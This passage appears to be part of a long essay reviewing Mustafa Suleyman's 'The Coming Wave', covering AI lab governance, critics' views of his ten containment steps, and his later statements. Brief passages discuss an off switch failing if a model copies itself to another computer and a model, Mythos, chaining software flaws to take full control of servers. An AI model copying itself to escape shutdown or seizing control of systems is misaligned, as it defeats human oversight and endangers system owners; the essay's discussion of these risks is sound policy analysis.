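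Google's later decisions are a test of Suleyman's account. In February 2025 the company dropped its 2018 public pledge, made after protests over Project Maven, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of unsuccessfully lobbying colleagues.

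Hassabis may have agreed with the 2025 change rather than lost an argument over it, since he co-wrote the blog post that accompanied it. If so, the case shows a different problem with relying on one person's influence: the person can change his mind, and nobody outside has any say.

Hassabis's position has since weakened too. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) linked the merger to Google's fear of falling behind. At the launch in April 2026, Hassabis told Ahmed and the rest of the audience that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered more than the commercial race, and that he was going to try. In August he gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Pichai.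 Engineers told Nolan that power was moving to California. Google disputes this, saying that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy and that Hassabis has an expanded role.

OpenAI is the best evidence for the founders' pessimism about legal structures. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its clear authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The global interest company would have faced the same danger, since its researchers could have walked out and it would have needed a source of computing power. However, the OpenAI directors gave only a vague public explanation for the dismissal. A board that had prepared its case and had some support among the staff might have fared better.

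Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, has gone further in writing outside control into its governing documents. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board, whereas independents would have held only a third of the seats on the 3-3-3 board. But under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's arrangements without the trustees' consent, so the trustees' power depended partly on stockholders choosing not to do so.

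Nolan writes that Anthropic also refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance when the Pentagon asked, and that the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. The refusal doesn't show that the trust made a difference, because the founders might have refused without it. A dispute in which the trustees and the founders wanted different things would be a clearer test.

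Anthropic's founders could design these arrangements because they had not sold the company. DeepMind's founders were last in that position in 2013, and accounts differ on how much choice they had about selling. Hodson says that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis did not need to sell, while *Book review* describes funding constraints that were becoming uncomfortable. If Hodson is right, the founders gave up their strongest bargaining position before they began negotiating the company's structure.

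## How did reviewers judge the book's governance proposals?

Suleyman could not get Alphabet to accept binding outside control of DeepMind, and the last chapter of *The Coming Wave* asks for a good deal more than that. Most reviewers took his warning seriously but had doubts about his remedies. He pictures ten steps as concentric circles, with the engineers at the centre and the whole public at the edge:

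1. Technical safety: an "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety, a legal minimum for companies' spending on safety research, and an emergency off switch.
2. Audits: testers with rights of access, who attack systems to find their weaknesses.
3. Choke points: controls on scarce inputs such as advanced chips, to slow development and buy time.
4. Makers: critics who go and work on the technology, and developers who build in controls from the start.
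5. Businesses: company structures that combine profit with a social purpose.
6. Governments: licences for advanced systems, a tax on automation, retraining, and technical staff of their own.
7. Alliances: an equivalent of the nuclear treaties, and an AI Audit Authority.
8. Culture: engineers who share their failures so that others can learn from them, as happens after plane crashes.
9. Movements: public pressure on everyone involved.
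10. Coherence: making the other nine reinforce one another.

Susanna Winter (2024), who reviewed the book for a law librarians' journal, notes that Suleyman called it a provocation and invited readers to improve the plan, so expecting finished legislation would be unfair. But most of the steps need someone with both the power and the motive to carry them out, and critics mainly pressed him on that.

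### Paying for safety research

Suleyman wants AI companies to spend at least 20% of their research and development budgets on safety. Reviewing the book for The Guardian, the Yale law professor Scott Shapiro (2023) objected that Suleyman doesn't say why companies would divert that money from rushing out new products. The book does propose making the minimum a legal requirement. Companies could then meet it without falling behind competitors, at least within one country, because those competitors would have to spend the money too.

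The law would also have to define safety research. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection aligned its models with the methods everyone was using to improve their "controllability and performance". A company could therefore count much of its ordinary product work towards the 20%, unless an auditor had the authority to overrule it.

American politics has moved away from this kind of rule. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that in March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. He puts the budget of the government's AI standards centre at $10 million, less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory earns.

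Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology, doubt that an Apollo programme for AI safety would work even if it were funded. Borrowing from the economist Richard Nelson, they contrast putting a man on the moon with lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was very difficult, but everyone could agree on what success would look like. They call AI safety a *wicked problem*, meaning that people disagree about the goal and have no test to show whether they have reached it.

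A LessWrong post on Suleyman's book, also titled *Book review*, makes a more useful distinction. It suggests that a large central project could suit interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because researchers roughly agree on what they want from it. They agree much less on how to give an AI the right goals, and one dominant project could discourage unusual approaches that might be safer. Suleyman could accept this and still keep most of his proposal by dividing the Apollo-sized budget among competing groups.

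### Elections

Shapiro also argued that a ban on AI in political advertising would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The amendment restricts government, however, not private companies. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked which voluntary commitments should become law, Suleyman included a rule against using AI models for electioneering. But he went on to describe a private ban, which large providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google would impose through their terms of service. He admitted that campaigns could still use models that were already freely available. He hoped only to make the practice a little harder and perhaps "a little bit more taboo".

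This avoids the constitutional problem, but terms of service work only if the provider learns of a breach. Microsoft, where Suleyman now works, at first said it had no evidence that Israel's government had broken its terms. Microsoft disabled some services in September 2025, after The Guardian reported that Israel's defence ministry might be using them for mass surveillance. In December, Suleyman told Bloomberg that the reporting was very good and that Microsoft had acted as soon as it knew.

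Shapiro expected ordinary legal and cultural resistance to slow the worst uses anyway. His example was the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of twin girls, went to prison for three years and had no reported imitators. That case involved one identifiable person and very little demand. Political advertising is harder to police because many campaigns would have a use for AI.

Shapiro also thought Suleyman had ignored the chance of another *AI winter*, a period when progress stalls and funding dries up. So far, no winter has come to provide the extra time Shapiro hoped for. Ferguson cites estimates that four large technology companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years, though he worries that revenue will fall short and the boom will end in a crash.

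Shapiro's last objection, made partly as a joke, was that if AI can solve climate change, as Suleyman hopes, we could wait a few years and ask ChatGPT-5, -6 or -7 how to contain AI. A model might well suggest a better treaty, but governments would still have to sign and obey it.

### Who would enforce a treaty?

Shapiro wrote that Suleyman doesn't indicate how anyone would enforce his treaty. In a passage that hints at coercion, Suleyman says preventing proliferation "means real censorship, possibly beyond national borders". Shapiro wasn't sure what this meant and didn't like the sound of it. Suleyman (2024) restated the plan that January in *Containment for AI*, calling for licences and treaties that would leave humanity capable, "at the limit, of saying no". He did not say who would punish a country that refused to comply.

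The nuclear arms control he takes as a model has been breaking down. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limits long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023. The institute still thinks the pragmatism that led Cold War rivals to cut their arsenals could make the AI race safer.

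In the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, Khooshabeh and Underwood complain that Suleyman relies too much on nation-states. They mention remedies that range from literal international government to smaller sacrifices of state power. They give too little credit to Suleyman's seventh step, which is international. But sovereign states can leave a treaty, as the United States and Russia have shown, so an AI Audit Authority would last only as long as the major powers wanted it to.

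Private actors are a further difficulty. Robert Wright's NonZero Newsletter agrees with Suleyman that AI and biotechnology are especially dangerous because a small group, or even one person, could use them to cause massive destruction. Such people do not sign treaties, so each government would have to police its own territory, and the others would need a way to check that it did. An authority strong enough for that job might also be strong enough to impose the censorship that worried Shapiro, so Suleyman needs to say where its powers would end.

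Mitcham and Fuchs asked whether any imaginable body could detect and stop dangerous AI development around the world, and whether Suleyman was practising the pessimism aversion he warns against. The charge of pessimism aversion seems a little unfair, since he spends most of the book explaining why containment will probably fail. It fits the final chapter better, where he gives little sense of which steps are likely. In 2024 they acknowledged that recent moves by the European Parliament and the US Congress to regulate AI could be read as attempts at the sixth and seventh steps, but they doubted that European or American leadership would be enough to establish global rules. By December 2025 European officials were discussing whether to loosen some of their rules. Suleyman told Bloomberg that this was good and showed regulators responding to feedback.

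### Are the steps unattainable?

In Air University's review, Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force called most if not all of the book's proposed steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of bureaucracy and cost, though he still thought they were a useful start to a discussion. He did not estimate the costs, and two of the steps have gone further than he suggested.

Audits exist in a weak form. In July 2023 Inflection and six other companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House that included internal and external security testing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking some companies to voluntarily submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release. The White House had postponed a version of the order in May, and Trump said he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. Cost and bureaucracy do not seem to have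 been the main obstacles.

Ferguson quotes Andy Hall's four requirements for effective regulation in the American tradition: independent experts, real consequences for staying out, wide participation, and an outside authority whose backing gives the judgements weight. The June order might provide the experts, but a company that ignores it appears to lose nothing.

Governments have done more with choke points. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, before the book appeared, and Suleyman called this "a declaration of economic war" in the 80,000 Hours interview. He guessed that the controls then in force slowed China by 30% to 50%, and expected them to have a larger effect with the next generation of chips.

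Suleyman's third step was meant to slow development so that regulators and defensive technology could catch up, but the American chip controls slow China while American companies go as fast as they can. In May 2026 Anthropic argued for tighter restrictions to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Ferguson fears that such a lead gives China a reason to seek control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most sophisticated chips. If he is right, the controls from Suleyman's third step are making the treaty in his seventh harder to get. Chips might still be the best answer to Shapiro's question about enforcement, because inspectors could count large data centres much more easily than copies of a program.

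### The favourable reviews

Joshua Huminski, a national security specialist at a Washington research centre, thought the book was more valuable for its proposed remedies than for its account of the problem. Writing in Diplomatic Courier in October 2023, he called the proposed steps "generally sensible" and singled out more safety researchers, audits, better business incentives and openness about failures. A strength of these measures is that companies could begin all of them without waiting for a treaty. Huminski thought a global AI weapons convention was very unlikely. He expected that governments could at best limit the damage from AI, not the technology itself.

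The LessWrong reviewer found nearly all the book's value in its first half and thought the advice "vaguely good, but likely too ordinary" for the challenge. For example, sharing lessons from failures has worked well in aviation, where investigators can study one crash and prevent the next, but the reviewer points out that it will work for AI only if failures become serious gradually. The off switch may also be of little use if a model can copy itself to another computer.

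Nathan Gardels, in *Containing AI In Open Societies*, an essay for Noema magazine, called the book "a major contribution". He liked that Suleyman went beyond regulation to bring critics and governments into building the technology. But Gardels would repair democracy first. He argues that social media carries information from one private space to another without creating a public sphere where citizens can deliberate. That is a problem for the movement in Suleyman's ninth step, because its members need some way to agree on what they want. Repairing democracy is a slow remedy to put first, though, if Suleyman is right about how quickly the technology will spread.

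Bill Gates recommended the book in December 2024 to "heads of state, business leaders, and anyone else who asks", according to extracts in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Recommends Four Books That 'Make Sense of the World'*. He called the agenda "appropriately ambitious" and mentioned the off switch and new global treaties. BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The ‘Three Main Risks’* also quotes him conceding that containment was "easier said than done". Gates had a personal interest, since he had invested in Inflection and co-founded Microsoft, where Suleyman was by then running the AI division.

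Suleyman's later statements are better evidence that he takes the proposals seriously, because they go against the industry's prevailing view. TechSpot reported that in August 2026 he called for taxes on some uses of AI and tighter testing of systems that could help bioterrorists. Both resemble measures in the book. He told Axios that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". In an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said "No, thanks!" to self-regulation of "the most dangerous tool ever invented".

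Ferguson wrote about the book in August 2023. According to the Bloomberg newsletter *The Sum of All Fears* (Karl, 2023), he was interested in what it said about the coming struggle between the United States and China. By June 2026 he was urging the two countries to negotiate AI arms control. He wrote that governments had paid "little heed" to the international regime Suleyman proposed in 2023. He meant a *Foreign Affairs* article in which Suleyman suggested bodies like those that deal with climate change and financial instability, but the book's seventh step has fared no better.

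### What the reviewers left out

Mitcham and Fuchs mention that Suleyman stressed ethics and safety when he founded DeepMind and that he presents himself as a model for others, but not that his attempts at oversight failed. Shapiro, Worley, Khooshabeh and Underwood, Huminski, Gardels, Winter and the LessWrong reviewer don't discuss those attempts. Wiblin did, but as an interviewer, and he called the story of the external advisory council "very striking".

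Ferguson comes close to the subject in his 2026 paper, where he writes that the most gifted of the AI pioneers, apparently Hassabis, "sold out cheaply to Google" and lost his autonomy. He does not connect this with the fifth step, Suleyman's proposals for businesses. The reviewers therefore judged that step without using the book's evidence of what happened when Suleyman tried something like it.

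### Warning about AI while building it

Shapiro remarked in passing that Suleyman did not support a moratorium and had just started an AI company. Wiblin made the point at greater length, noting that the book calls for ways of "buying time, slowing down", yet Suleyman's company, Inflection, was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. Wiblin added that Inflection might soon train a model 10 or even 100 times larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Suleyman said the company was running 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would have 22,000 by December 2023.

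Suleyman acknowledged that limits on the free release of powerful models would help companies like his, and called this "a bit of a total conflict of interest". He still believed he was right, and hoped that other people would make the argument too.

Suleyman did not accept that Inflection was speeding up a dangerous race. He said the main threat was the spread of power to large numbers of people, and that training one large model was not dangerous in itself. But in the same interview he predicted that freely available models would stay only two to three years behind the best ones, which implies that many people would soon have access to any capability Inflection achieved at the frontier.

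Suleyman also argued that governments and companies would build these models whether or not he took part, because their incentives were so strong. This may be true of Inflection, but every laboratory can say the same, and if all of them act on it, nobody slows down. The argument better supports laws that bind everyone, which he favoured. He added that taking part gave him a seat at the White House and a chance to influence the rules. So he thought Inflection could affect policy even though it was too small to affect the race. Both could be true, though the commitments he helped to shape were voluntary.

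Suleyman tried the fifth step himself at Inflection, which he had made a public benefit corporation. He told Wiblin it was "not an AGI company" and was not trying to build superintelligence. In March 2024 he left for Microsoft, which also hired most of Inflection's staff. The company's legal form could not prevent this, because it binds directors and not employees, who can resign and work elsewhere.

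Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI or superintelligence independently until a revised agreement removed that restriction in October 2025. The next month, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. He told Bloomberg that superintelligence means a system that can learn any new task and outperform all humans combined at every task. He wants a *humanist superintelligence* that stays "on our team, aligned to human interests". This describes the result he hopes for but includes no test for whether a particular system would turn out that way.

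Suleyman's account of when he would stop has also changed. In 2023 he named two capabilities, autonomy and *recursive self-improvement*, in which a model improves its own code or retrains itself. He told Wiblin that when the time came to step back from them, "then I will." In December 2025 he said that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with the potential to run away from human control until the company could prove the system would remain safe. Proof is a demanding condition, but he also spoke of approaching "with caution" systems that set their own goals, improve their own code or act autonomously, with more audits and openness, which is a weaker promise than stepping back.

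Suleyman also saw no sign at that point that AI systems were operating autonomously, and thought they might do so in five or perhaps ten years. Six months later, Ferguson described Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found several flaws in the software behind most of the world's servers and combined them into a way of taking full control. Mythos did not have to set its own goals to do this, but its ability to do it suggests that Suleyman's timetable was too slow.

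Suleyman told Bloomberg that AI did not need emergency regulation. Asked whether he sounded more optimistic than in 2023 because he now worked at Microsoft, he said he still wanted the international bodies he had proposed then, and that work on them had to start now because they take so long to build. Until those bodies exist, Microsoft will decide whether its own proof of safety is good enough.
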